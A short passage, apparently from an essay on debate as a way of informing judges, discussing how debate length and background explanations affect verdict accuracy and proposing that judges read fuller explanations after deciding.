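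A longer debate doesn't necessarily teach the judge more, since debaters can fill the space with repetition or attacks on each other's sources. Some background can also improve the verdict. In the iceberg debate, cutting the explanation of "displacement" would have saved time but reduced accuracy.

When the verdict doesn't depend on the background, judges could decide from the short version and then read a fuller explanation. The explanation couldn't sway a verdict they had already given, and if someone knew the right answer, it could also serve as a debriefing. Reading it would still take time, so this makes most sense for judges who will use what they learn, such as doctors deciding whether to prescribe the drug.
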